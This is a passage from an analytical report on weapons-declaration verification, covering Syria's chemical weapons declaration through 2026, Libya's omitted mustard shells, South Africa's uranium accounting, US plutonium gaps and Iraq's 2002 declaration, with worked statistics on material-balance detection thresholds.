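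Seventeen minutes of firing mustard shells could do severe harm to a town without gas masks, and American officials had been told during a war that no such shells existed. The OPCW had worked from a false declaration for more than seven years. Its inspectors visited Libya regularly, but their job was to verify the declared stock and its destruction, and no government gave them a reason to look elsewhere. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* says that the discovery left the true size of the stockpile uncertain, although the new government's openness increased confidence. The omission came to light only after a change of government, as undeclared weapons later did in Syria.

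Libya remains a good model of how a state can give up a nuclear programme, because the IAEA could question Khan's associates and read the suppliers' records, but it is a poor model for chemical disarmament, because inspectors had no comparable outside record of the shells. Libya's decision to volunteer 2,000 extra bombs and 2,000 tonnes of industrial chemicals probably also made it seem less likely to be hiding 517 shells.

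## Syria's chemical weapons declaration, from 2013 to 2026

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and the UN Security Council made it binding. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. Bashar al-Assad's government asked OPCW staff to help with its declaration and submitted it on 23 October.

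Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). It first disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025). The current count of 26 locations probably includes some that Syria added later, though the Associated Press (2026) gives 26 as the original figure.

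Syria said it could not destroy the chemicals itself, so other countries sent ships to take them away. The last shipment left on 22 June 2014. The OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals by January 2016 and of all 27 declared production facilities by July 2018. As in Russia, this verification covered only what the state had declared.

### Checking a declaration without documents

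OPCW staff had found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and in April 2014 several member states questioned it too. That month the OPCW sent experts, later known as the Declaration Assessment Team, to Syria to establish whether the declaration was accurate and complete.

The team wanted to compare the declaration with original documents, but Syria often said that these did not exist or that it could not obtain them. The two sides therefore agreed on other ways to gather evidence. The team held technical meetings with Syrian experts, interviewed people who had worked on the weapons, visited sites and took samples. When the results contradicted the declaration or each other, the team recorded an "outstanding issue" and asked Syria to resolve it with a document, an amendment or a better explanation.

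In an invented example, Syria declares that it once had 100 tonnes of an ingredient for sarin, hands over 60 and says it used the other 40 in tests before 2013. Inspectors can weigh the 60 tonnes but have no records of the tests. A former engineer describes a few small trials that would have needed about 5 tonnes. The remaining 35 tonnes become an issue, and Syria has to produce either the chemical or evidence of what happened to it.

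Syrian officials attended the interviews and the sampling, and the team gave them copies of its recordings, photographs and laboratory results. This made it harder for Syria to claim that the team had invented evidence. But weapons scientists had to answer questions in front of officials of a government that jailed and killed its opponents, so they had good reason to repeat the official account.

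The count of issues changed slowly:

| Date | Raised since 2014 | Resolved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| May 2026 | 26 | 7 | 19 |

These totals are a poor measure of how much Syria was hiding. Syria could close some issues just by submitting a document. In others, the team could not fully verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients, and several thousand large munitions.

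### Seventeen amendments

Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021, according to al-bab (2021). The OPCW lists what it added as a result of the team's work:

- one production facility
- four research facilities, including the Scientific Studies and Research Centre (SSRC), the state agency behind the weapons programme
- research on five more chemical agents
- several thousand munitions
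- equipment at several sites
- details of weapons tests

Syria had prepared the declaration in a few weeks during a civil war, so some corrections were to be expected. Officials in a hurry might overlook a workshop or miscount old shells, but they are much less likely to have forgotten the agency that had developed the weapons, or research on five chemical agents.

The amendments were also incomplete. Syria admitted to more research but did not declare all the types and quantities of weapons that the team believed it had produced at declared facilities. Iraq had similarly admitted only part of its germ weapons programme in July 1995. A government loses little by conceding what inspectors can already show, and it can then present the amendment as cooperation. But each substantial addition also showed that Syria's previous declaration had been incomplete.

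### The chemical found at Barzah

The SSRC had laboratories at Barzah and Jamrayah, near Damascus. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspectors to visit both twice a year and take samples. At Barzah they detected a chemical listed under entry 2.B.04 of the Convention. Inspectors also saw large quantities of another chemical with both civilian and military uses.

Entry 2.B.04 covers a broad family of compounds in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a methyl, ethyl or propyl group. Sarin and VX contain such a bond, which usually survives when the agent breaks down in water or soil. Some nerve agent ingredients belong to the same family, so a trace could come from an ingredient used to make an agent or from an agent that has decayed. It could also have an innocent source, because the family includes some flame retardants.

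The OPCW's 2023 note gives only the chemical's category, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations fits best. The detection justified asking Syria what the chemical was for, but it did not show that anyone had made a nerve agent at Barzah. If the chemical had an ordinary use, staff could probably have shown the inspectors an invoice or a laboratory notebook. The matter was still unresolved in September 2023.

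### The factory Syria said it had never used

The evidence was stronger at a production facility that Syria said it had never used to make chemical weapons. According to al-bab (2020), the OPCW reviewed all its information, including samples, and concluded that this "indicates that production and/or weaponisation of chemical warfare nerve agents" took place there. The OPCW's published report did not name the facility. A journalist who had seen a confidential report by the team had earlier described similar disputes over two sites, one of them an underground facility called Hafir on the outskirts of Damascus.

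The phrase "and/or" reflects the limits of the evidence. Making sarin and filling bombs with it can leave much the same residue, so a sample may show that a nerve agent was present without showing which activity took place. As in North Korea, the samples also could not show the quantity.

If Syria had only built the factory, it had no output to declare. Once it admitted to making nerve agent there, it would have to say how much and show what it had done with the agent. This may be why Syria kept denying that it had used the factory after it had conceded so much else.

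Another open issue concerned al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit the site a month earlier, and that the strikes had also destroyed two gas cylinders that were crucial evidence about the 2018 attack on Douma. The OPCW wrote three times to ask about the damage and received no answer. Israel has often bombed Syria, so the strike may well have happened, but Syria could have supported its account with photographs or let inspectors examine the wreckage.

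### Sarin after the declared stock was gone

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun, 15 months after the OPCW verified the destruction of the last chemicals Syria had declared. Investigators for the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW's own investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had also used chemical weapons at Ltamenah on three days in March 2017.

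In June 2018 the OPCW's member states concluded that Syria's use of chemical weapons directly implied that it had not declared and destroyed all of them. If the attacks were correctly attributed to Syria, this is hard to dispute, but it does not show when the omission began. Syria could have held back sarin or its ingredients in 2013, which would make its original declaration false. Or it could have bought new ingredients and made more, and it may have done both. Nidal Sheikhani, who runs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, says the government used shell companies abroad to import ingredients (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*).

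Chlorine made the declaration harder to verify. By September 2023 the OPCW's fact-finders had confirmed 14 cases of its use in Syria, compared with three each for sarin and mustard. Waterworks use chlorine to purify drinking water, and a state does not have to declare it as a weapon unless it intends to use it as one. Inspectors could have checked every cylinder at a waterworks without learning that the air force would later drop some of them as weapons.

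In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah, and to resolve all outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote. From that month Syria refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert and made financial and other demands, which the OPCW said were incompatible with Syria's obligations. The two sides had held 24 rounds of consultations by February 2021, but the dispute blocked the next round for more than two years.

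Syria also sent the OPCW more than 200 diplomatic notes, many accusing armed groups of chemical weapons activities. The accusations had some basis, since UN and OPCW investigators had found the Islamic State group responsible for two mustard attacks. But they did not explain what inspectors had found in the government's laboratories and factories.

### Access after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria's obligations under the Convention did not change, but the new government told the OPCW that it did not know what the old one had left out of the declaration, so it would have to declare weapons and sites as searchers found them. The OPCW suspected more than 100 undeclared sites, including military bases, airfields and research centres.

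Inspectors visited nine of these places in March and April 2025 and had visited more than 20 by March 2026. In August 2025 they interviewed experts from the old government's national authority, the office that had dealt with the OPCW. The OPCW reported that September that the experts had provided information Syria had never disclosed. These experts no longer had to protect Assad's government, though some may have wanted to protect themselves. The new authorities later arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the weapons programme.

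Samples from one undeclared place in April 2025 contained signs of nerve agents. In August inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent. The OPCW's reports do not name either agent. By March the OPCW thought that Syria might have to declare at least four of the places its inspectors had visited.

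The new government has also had failures. After inspectors visited the Aleppo area in January 2026, it emerged that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location there. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which was unfinished in May.

The new authorities also began handing over documents, giving the OPCW 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and three more in March, about 50,000 pages altogether. By June Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, put the total at more than 60,000 pages. In October, according to Syria's state news agency SANA, Sheikhani said it had reached about 100,000 documents, covering how the programme made, stored and transported its weapons and who gave the orders to use them. That figure is his, not the OPCW's. Even the lower figure makes it hard to accept the old government's claims that many of its records did not exist or were out of reach.

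On 17 March 2026 the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria because of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States. They resumed work there that spring.

### The discoveries of May 2026

In early May an OPCW team set out for several undeclared places near the northern coast and in central Syria. On 24 May, while the team was still at work, the OPCW reported that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. It had also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

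Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council on 4 June that the rockets included the type used in Ghouta. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

The bombs reveal more than the rockets about what Syria did after it joined the Convention, because they link the undeclared stock to attacks in 2017, when Syria was supposed to have no chemical weapons left. The rockets show that Syria still had undeclared weapons of a type used before it joined. The bombs' matching design does not prove that they came from the same batch as those used in 2017, but it fits the investigators' earlier conclusion about who carried out the attacks.

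Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Britain called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world.

The cache could have been planted, but that would not explain why the OPCW had been asking about missing munitions long before Assad's opponents took power, or why his own government had admitted to several thousand that it had not originally declared. His opponents also had no air force and little use for aerial bombs. Still, Russia could reasonably point out that Syria's new leaders had fought Assad, have an interest in blaming him, and were helping the inspectors find evidence. Israel's role in the case against Iran raises a similar problem.

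### The new declaration and the destruction of 42 bombs

Syria then added some of its discoveries to its declaration. Nakamitsu told the Security Council on 3 September that Syria had declared another production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty chemical munitions, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Syria also declared two storage facilities, which appear to be where the new government keeps what it has found rather than two more of Assad's secret depots.

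In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions inside Syria. The bombs were in the Convention's third category, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for using chemical weapons. A state must declare empty bombs designed to carry a chemical agent, but destroying them does not account for any missing sarin. By contrast, the undeclared munitions found in Libya after 2011 contained mustard agent.

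The OPCW's members restored Syria's rights before its declaration was complete. In November 2025 they authorised the Executive Council to decide whether to restore them in light of any progress made. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Less than seven weeks earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the steps demanded in 2020. Governments were evidently rewarding the new authorities for their cooperation, which was sensible, since those authorities had not written the false declaration and the OPCW needed their help to correct it.

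Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told its annual conference on 24 November that early that month her staff had also identified what they believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She and several Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work.

A day earlier Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies and disaster management, had told the same conference that his country had destroyed a first chemical "missile" under OPCW supervision. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that he called it a historic turning point. It is unclear whether he meant one of the 42 bombs or another weapon.

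### Confirmed suspicions and missing tonnes

The OPCW's main suspicion was correct. Syria had failed to declare munitions, at least one production facility and a chemical for making nerve agents. Investigators have not yet said publicly whether the undeclared facility supplied the sarin for the 2017 attacks, or whether it was connected to the factory that Syria denied using.

The discoveries have done much less to settle the quantities. In 2023 the OPCW could not account for several thousand large munitions. Even if that meant only 2,000, and all 42 bombs were among them, the bombs would make up about 2%:

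42 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.02

The bombs were empty, so destroying them also did not help account for the several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients whose fate was unknown. Some of those chemicals may have gone into attacks, leaked away or existed only in false records, and others may still be in an undiscovered store.

This helps to explain why, according to the OPCW, 19 issues were open when Assad fell and 19 were still open in May 2026, after more than a year of access. Inspectors usually have to account for a whole stock to close an issue. A new find may make that harder at first, because they then have to work out how many more bombs there were and what they were meant to carry.

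Syrian ambassador Mohamad Katoub, who doubts the declaration will ever be fully accurate, told the Arms Control Association's magazine in May that Israeli airstrikes and the wider conflict had complicated the search. Flatoff recounts that after Assad's fall, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them away from radicals. The strikes may have destroyed dangerous weapons, but inspectors must now work out from the rubble how many there were.

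Katoub's doubt is probably justified. Inspectors cannot weigh sarin that the air force used years ago, and the people who know how much it took may be dead, abroad or facing trial. Documents from the time could fill some of the gaps. The OPCW has to register each one separately and compare it with the 19 open issues. In March 2026, when it had about 50,000 pages, it warned that this would take significant time.

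## Honest declarations that contained errors

Declarations from states that are not hiding weapons also often contain discrepancies. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, puts the country's highly enriched uranium at that time at over 800 kilograms. South Africa did not explain in its initial report why it had made the uranium. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had secretly built and later dismantled six nuclear devices.

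South Africa probably had no duty to disclose its former nuclear weapons programme earlier. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not apply retroactively and that the IAEA had been asked to check material and facilities, not programmes that had ended. South Africa had melted the bombs' uranium into ingots and listed it with its other nuclear material, so its initial report could be complete without mentioning the bombs.

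The Institute for Science and International Security says inspectors suspected a weapons program when they saw how much weapon-grade uranium metal South Africa had declared. Demetrius Perricos, who led the later weapons checks, says in the PNNL interviews that the research reactor could not have needed so much, and that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself if de Klerk had not given his speech.

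### A gap of about two bombs

The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant should leave in either the enriched product or the leftover depleted uranium. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" in this balance at the pilot plant that had made the bomb material, but did not give its size. South Africa later said publicly that the uncertainty in the calculation was 526 kilograms, more than five times the discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994) that between 88 and 105 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing, compared with the roughly 50 kilograms in each South African bomb.

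The likely cause was dull. The plant had measured its enriched uranium carefully but not its depleted uranium, which its managers considered almost worthless. They had filled hundreds of cylinders with it in layers, and the share of uranium-235 varied from 0.2% to 0.6%. South Africa put the average at 0.456%, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. There were about 370,643 kilograms of the stuff, so two standard errors come to:

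2 × 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 526 kg

One standard error is therefore 263 kilograms, and the gap was at most 0.4 of that. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about a third of the time. This supports South Africa's declaration only weakly, because a balance this imprecise would not have revealed the removal of two bomb cores either.

### When a gap should raise an alarm

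Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure its balance to within 1%, a standard error of 10 kilograms. Even if nobody takes anything, the calculated gap will be more than 10 kilograms from zero in about one year in three. Inspectors who investigated every gap would spend their lives chasing errors, so they set a threshold. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of innocent years, and if the errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is:

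1.645 × 10 = 16.45 kg

If the operator takes 8 kilograms, about enough for one bomb, the alarm sounds only when measurement error adds at least another 8.45 kilograms to the gap. That is 0.845 standard errors, so about four in five such thefts would go undetected. Inspectors could catch half of them by lowering the threshold to 8 kilograms, but they would then accuse an innocent operator in about one year in five.

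Solving this problem requires more precise measurements. An 8-kilogram loss can be caught 95% of the time, with false alarms still at 5%, only if it equals at least 3.29 standard errors (1.645 to reach the alarm threshold and 1.645 to clear it reliably). The standard error would therefore have to fall to 2.4 kilograms, or about 0.24% of what the plant handles.

Waiting sometimes makes an alarm more likely too. If the operator takes 8 kilograms every year for nine years, the total is 72 kilograms. If the yearly errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard error of the total grows only to 30 kilograms and the chance of an alarm rises to about 77%. But if the same faulty scale causes the same error each year, the standard error grows to 90 kilograms and the chance stays at 20%.

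### Fifteen years of plant records

South Africa could offer the IAEA better evidence than its material balance, in the form of old operating records. Safeguards rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but many of the pilot plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors compared operating logs, shutdowns and electricity use with the declared output. One inspector recalls in the PNNL interviews that the team reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators.

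South Africa also let the inspectors take samples of the records. The FBI and agencies in other countries tested the samples' age, and all of them arrived at the right dates. The inspector had never doubted the records, because the people who filled them in had personal quirks that he thought nobody could fake. The dating is better evidence, though it shows only when somebody wrote an entry, not whether it was true.

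From these records the inspectors could estimate how much uranium the plant could have produced, including what it had lost to chemical reactions. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's capacity. A similar discrepancy at a second plant, which made only reactor fuel, remained unresolved.

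*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article in the IAEA's bulletin, explains that South Africa's initial report needed several corrections because inspections had found errors and operators had replaced estimates with measurements. Measuring the uranium in thousands of waste drums took years and, according to Albright, slightly increased the declared stock.

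### Checking weapons that no longer existed

After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA had to establish that South Africa had kept no bombs. Inspectors interviewed the programme's main staff and traced the enriched uranium through the accounts of the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the devices. Each bomb had a logbook, and the inspectors matched the numbers in it to surviving parts. They could not trace the natural and depleted uranium, because neither organisation had recorded transfers of what it regarded as ordinary metal.

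One exchange was especially good evidence of South Africa's honesty. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA team, describes it in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). Inspectors took a metal fragment from an explosives test site near Potchefstroom, and a laboratory unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on it. They questioned the South Africans without revealing the result. The South Africans said the test parts had been made on the same lathes as the bombs' uranium. Iran also blamed contaminated equipment for uranium particles found there, but it knew about the particles when it gave that explanation.

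South African officials had not been truthful about everything. In 1992 they told inspectors that a shed at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, was an air force store and workshop. The shed stood over a shaft dug for nuclear tests. Kelley, who dates the episode to 1993, recalls that a stand for draining engine oil hid the opening. Officials also described Building 5000, near Pretoria, as an abandoned general-purpose reactor laboratory, but staff had used it to test a bomb core. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, workers had torn out walls and flooring at the bomb factory so that the government could plausibly deny the programme. On 17 March 1993 De Klerk ordered staff to destroy the weapons papers, and they finished the day before his speech.

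For about 17 months, South Africa cooperated fully on its uranium while lying about what the uranium had been for. The IAEA concluded in 1992 that it had found no evidence of an incomplete inventory. That conclusion was probably right, but its inspectors had missed a nuclear test shaft.

Even after the admission, South Africa would not name its foreign suppliers, and it refused a request to see a workshop at the Somchem arms plant that wound tubes from filament, a technique also used for centrifuges. Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* notes that some analysts still worry about the accounting. Nobody can easily repeat the inspectors' work because they burned truckloads of South African weapons papers in the desert to keep the designs from spreading, and the IAEA later lost most of its own notes. A file clerk destroyed some of the last remaining notes in 2009.

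Perhaps the best reason to believe South Africa's inventory is that no hidden stock of bomb material has come to light since the African National Congress took power in 1994. The ANC had suggested in 1992 that the white government was hiding such material, and once in power it had every reason to expose it, as new governments in Libya and Syria exposed what their predecessors had hidden. In 2010 the IAEA formally concluded that it had no indication of undeclared nuclear material in South Africa.

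### America's missing plutonium

In February 1996 the US Department of Energy (DOE) published a history of American plutonium since 1944. It was not strictly a national declaration, since no treaty required it. DOE's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of that history, gives the total difference between the books and the measured stock as 2.8 tonnes. The government had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes, so the gap was:

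2.8 ÷ 111.4 ≈ 2.5%

The 2.8-tonne plutonium gap was enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. A later update reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes, according to Inside Defense. That 0.4-tonne correction was about 30 times the most plutonium Albright thought North Korea might have hidden in 1992.

In Sokolski's volume, the physicist Charles Ferguson discusses the combined total of almost six tonnes of American plutonium and bomb-usable uranium that is unaccounted for. Officials have usually blamed poor measurements, clerical errors, and material stuck in pipes, filters and machines. Most of the gap dates from the early Cold War, when speed took priority over bookkeeping at the factories. Some of the plutonium is probably in the waste. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* adds that the records for the first 25 years have gaps, and that the government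 had apparently underestimated how much plutonium it lost in production.

These explanations are plausible for most of the gap, but officials could give them just as easily for stolen material. Sokolski writes that at least 100 kilograms of American weapons-grade uranium went from a private contractor to Israel's bomb programme in the 1960s. Ferguson, more cautiously, calls this an alleged diversion. If it happened, the missing uranium became part of a discrepancy that officials were used to explaining away. No international inspectors have tested the American explanations the way the IAEA tested South Africa's.

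The United States disclosed an embarrassing number that it could have kept secret, which counts in its favour. But with thousands of warheads, it risked little by admitting to sloppy accounts.

### Albania's bunkers

Albania's omission was much larger than Libya's. Albania had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by the time the treaty took effect in 1997, but it didn't declare its stock of about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, until 2003. It said it had found the containers in mountain bunkers near Tirana. The stock dated from Enver Hoxha's communist dictatorship and had probably come from China. In July 2007, Albania became the first state to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons.

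Albania's stock held about ten times as much agent as Gaddafi's government had left out of Libya's declaration. But the Libyan officials who filed the false declaration served the same government that had acquired the shells, whereas Albania's communists had lost power years before the country had to file a declaration. Their successors could easily have known nothing about the bunkers. The claim that they had forgotten them rests largely on Albania's word, but it is believable because Albania reported the stock itself and then got rid of it.

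### Telling error from deceit

The size of a discrepancy says little about whether a state is lying. The United States has an apparently innocent gap of tonnes, while North Korea's false account may have concealed only a few kilograms. A perfect balance isn't reassuring either, since Iraq and Iran both balanced their books with false losses. In the imaginary plutonium plant, with its standard error of 10 kilograms, the gap should be under 1 kilogram in only about 8% of years. Five such years in a row would happen by chance about three times in a million:

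0.08⁵ ≈ 0.000003

A state's response to the first discrepancy is a better sign of whether its declaration was honest than the discrepancy itself. North Korea let inspectors take swipe samples but refused further access once the results contradicted its declaration. Iraq changed its figures whenever new evidence appeared. South Africa kept supplying records and access, and the discrepancy in its declaration shrank as inspectors learned more.

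A patient deceiver could imitate much of this behaviour. A government risks little by being open about everything on its list if the hidden stock is somewhere else, and in 1992 friendly South African officials told inspectors a cover story. An ink test would probably expose 15 years of logs forged in a hurry. But a government that planned ahead could have its staff write slightly false logs every day, on paper of the right age.

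At a plant like South Africa's, the lie could be tiny. To hide 50 kilograms of uranium-235, about one bomb's worth, the staff would only have to overstate how much was left in the depleted uranium:

50 ÷ 370,643 ≈ 0.0135 percentage points

The declared average would be 0.470% instead of 0.456%. Inspectors could discover this by measuring the cylinders themselves, since the contents of several hundred cylinders are harder to alter than a logbook. But to detect the lie 95% of the time, they would need a standard error of about 0.004 percentage points, roughly one-seventeenth of the one South Africa reported.

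## Iraq's 2002 declaration and the mistaken judgment that it was false

Unlike South Africa, which persuaded the IAEA that the gap in its uranium accounts was innocent, Iraq could not dispel suspicion in 2002, even though its main claim was by then true. That November, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and about a month to produce a "currently accurate, full and complete" declaration of its weapons programmes. UN inspectors returned on 27 November after almost four years away, and Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages on 7 December.

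Iraq's central claim was that it had no weapons of mass destruction when inspectors left in 1998 and had not designed, bought, made or stored any since. On 19 December Hans Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA gave the Security Council their first assessments of the declaration. The Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration* (2002) includes their briefings and the response of the American secretary of state, Colin Powell.

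Blix found little that was new in the declaration. The biological part was essentially a rearranged declaration from 1997, and the chemical and missile parts followed versions from 1996. Iraq had left out a table of growth media imports that it had given a UN panel in 1999, and Blix wanted to know why. But Iraq also volunteered some awkward facts. It said it had repaired chemical equipment that UNSCOM had destroyed and was using it to make chlorine. It also reported that its Al Samoud missile had exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres in 13 test flights, once reaching 183. Separately, it handed over the list of chemical munitions that its officials had taken from an UNSCOM inspector in 1998.

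Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove the declaration's central claim. Most of the old questions remained open because Iraq had too little evidence to support its account, and inspectors had information contradicting it in only a few cases. The one he mentioned was anthrax, where there were signs that Iraq had misreported how much it made and destroyed between 1988 and 1991.

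ElBaradei said that Iraq's account of its nuclear work before 1991 had not changed in substance since 1998 and fitted what the IAEA had found. He still had to check what Iraq had done since the inspectors left.

Powell was much less cautious. He called the gaps a "material breach" of Iraq's obligations. On whether Iraq had the weapons, he said, "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise."

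### The American list of omissions

The same day, the U.S. Department of State's *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002) listed the gaps under eight headings. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq three months later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about 1,500 people, then searched the country for weapons. The table compares the American charges with the results. The results come mainly from the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* (2004) and from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed.

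| American charge in December 2002 | What investigators concluded after the invasion |
|---|---|
| At least 2,160 kg of growth media unaccounted for, enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax | No stocks of biological agents; Iraq had probably destroyed the last of them by 1992 but could not document it |
| A larger missile that Iraq falsely said stayed within 150 km, and fuels for a class of missile it did not admit having | Iraq did have missiles that flew too far |
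| Attempts to buy uranium from Niger | No evidence of any attempt |
| No new information about VX | No credible sign of chemical weapons production after 1991 |
| No proof of what happened to 550 mustard shells, 400 bombs suited to biological weapons, and hundreds or thousands of tons of chemical ingredients | No substantial chemical stocks; remains of up to 25 biological bombs never found |
| Nearly 30,000 empty chemical munitions unaccounted for | No substantial chemical stocks |
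| Drones linked to spraying chemical or biological agents | The belief that Iraq meant its drones for biological weapons was wrong |
| Mobile factories for biological weapons | No evidence that they existed |

The word "substantial" is needed because American troops found scattered chemical munitions made before 1991. Investigators established that Iraq had no usable arsenal, but they never traced every shell and drum on the list.

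The figure of 2,160 kilograms came from UNSCOM, and Iraq had not explained it. But Powell described it misleadingly when he told reporters that Iraq could have produced 26,000 litres of anthrax and then complained that the declaration did not mention "this stockpile". UNSCOM had found only that some powder was unaccounted for, and by 2002 any powder left from the 1980s was long past its guarantee date.

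The charge about missile range was correct, and the commission called it almost the only thing American intelligence had got right about Iraq's weapons. It was an odd example of concealment, though, because Iraq had reported the 13 long flights itself. Iraq did dispute UNSCOM's view that the parts it was using were not allowed in the missile.

The charge about drones was half right. In 1995 Iraq had admitted testing a pilotless MiG-21 in 1991 that was meant to carry a biological spray system. If Iraq denied in 2002 any link between its drones and biological weapons, the denial was false about the 1991 aircraft but not necessarily about the drones it had in 2002.

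### Uranium from Niger and a source called Curveball

Two of the eight charges accused Iraq of leaving out things that apparently never existed. The first concerned uranium from Niger. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service, reportedly Italy's, told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded in March 2002 that the story was not credible. In October, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed deal, and the bureau warned other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were authentic.

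The State Department put the charge on its December list anyway. Its intelligence bureau had asked for a note calling the claim "dubious", but the published version omitted the note. The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence but did not receive it for almost seven weeks. On 3 March 2003, less than a month after receiving the papers, the agency told American diplomats that the papers were forgeries. According to the National Security Archive, the forgeries were crude, with names and titles that did not match the officials in office on the dates of the letters.

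France had also told the Americans that it had information, which it believed, about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger. That looked like independent support until France disclosed that it had relied on the same forgeries. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence but has not published it.

The second charge was that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Virtually all of the American agencies' information about them came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission blamed the Defense Department for failing to vet him, and CIA analysts for relying on him because his stories fitted what they already believed. Some intelligence officials came to doubt him before the war, but nobody told Powell, who was preparing a speech to the Security Council and trying to remove weak material from it.

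Curveball's story was plausible because Iraq had considered making biological agents in mobile plants in the 1980s, before it built Al Hakam. After the invasion, American forces captured two trailers that seemed to match his description. The Survey Group concluded that their makers had almost certainly designed them only to generate hydrogen.

Iraq said in its declaration that its vehicles were for refrigeration and food testing. American officials counted that denial as an omission because they believed Curveball. They treated Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes similarly. Powell said the tubes could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story. The Survey Group later concluded that rockets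 were the best explanation.

Investigators disagree about who was mainly at fault. The commission found that analysts had done poor work but had not been under political pressure. The Arms Control Association puts more of the blame on senior officials, who ignored assessments that cast doubt on the nuclear claims. These findings are compatible. On Niger, at least, the State Department had a correct warning from its own experts and published the charge without mentioning it.

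### Three judgments about one declaration

American officials ran together three judgments that needed separate evidence:

- The declaration was incomplete.
- Its central claim was false.
- Iraq therefore had weapons.

A declaration can be incomplete and still be right about the main point, as South Africa's was despite the errors inspectors found. A false central claim also does not prove that a country has weapons. If Iraq had secretly restarted design work in 2000 but built nothing, its central claim would have been false, but it would have had no weapons to find.

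Only the first judgment was correct. Iraq had not answered UNSCOM's old questions, and the Survey Group found other omissions. Iraq's security services ran laboratories around Baghdad that Iraq should have declared and that UN inspectors never knew about. Some had equipment suitable for biological weapons research, though the Survey Group found no evidence that anyone had used it for that. An Iraqi official had also kept seed stocks, which are samples of live microbes that a laboratory can use to grow more. The Americans' list included neither the laboratories nor the seed stocks.

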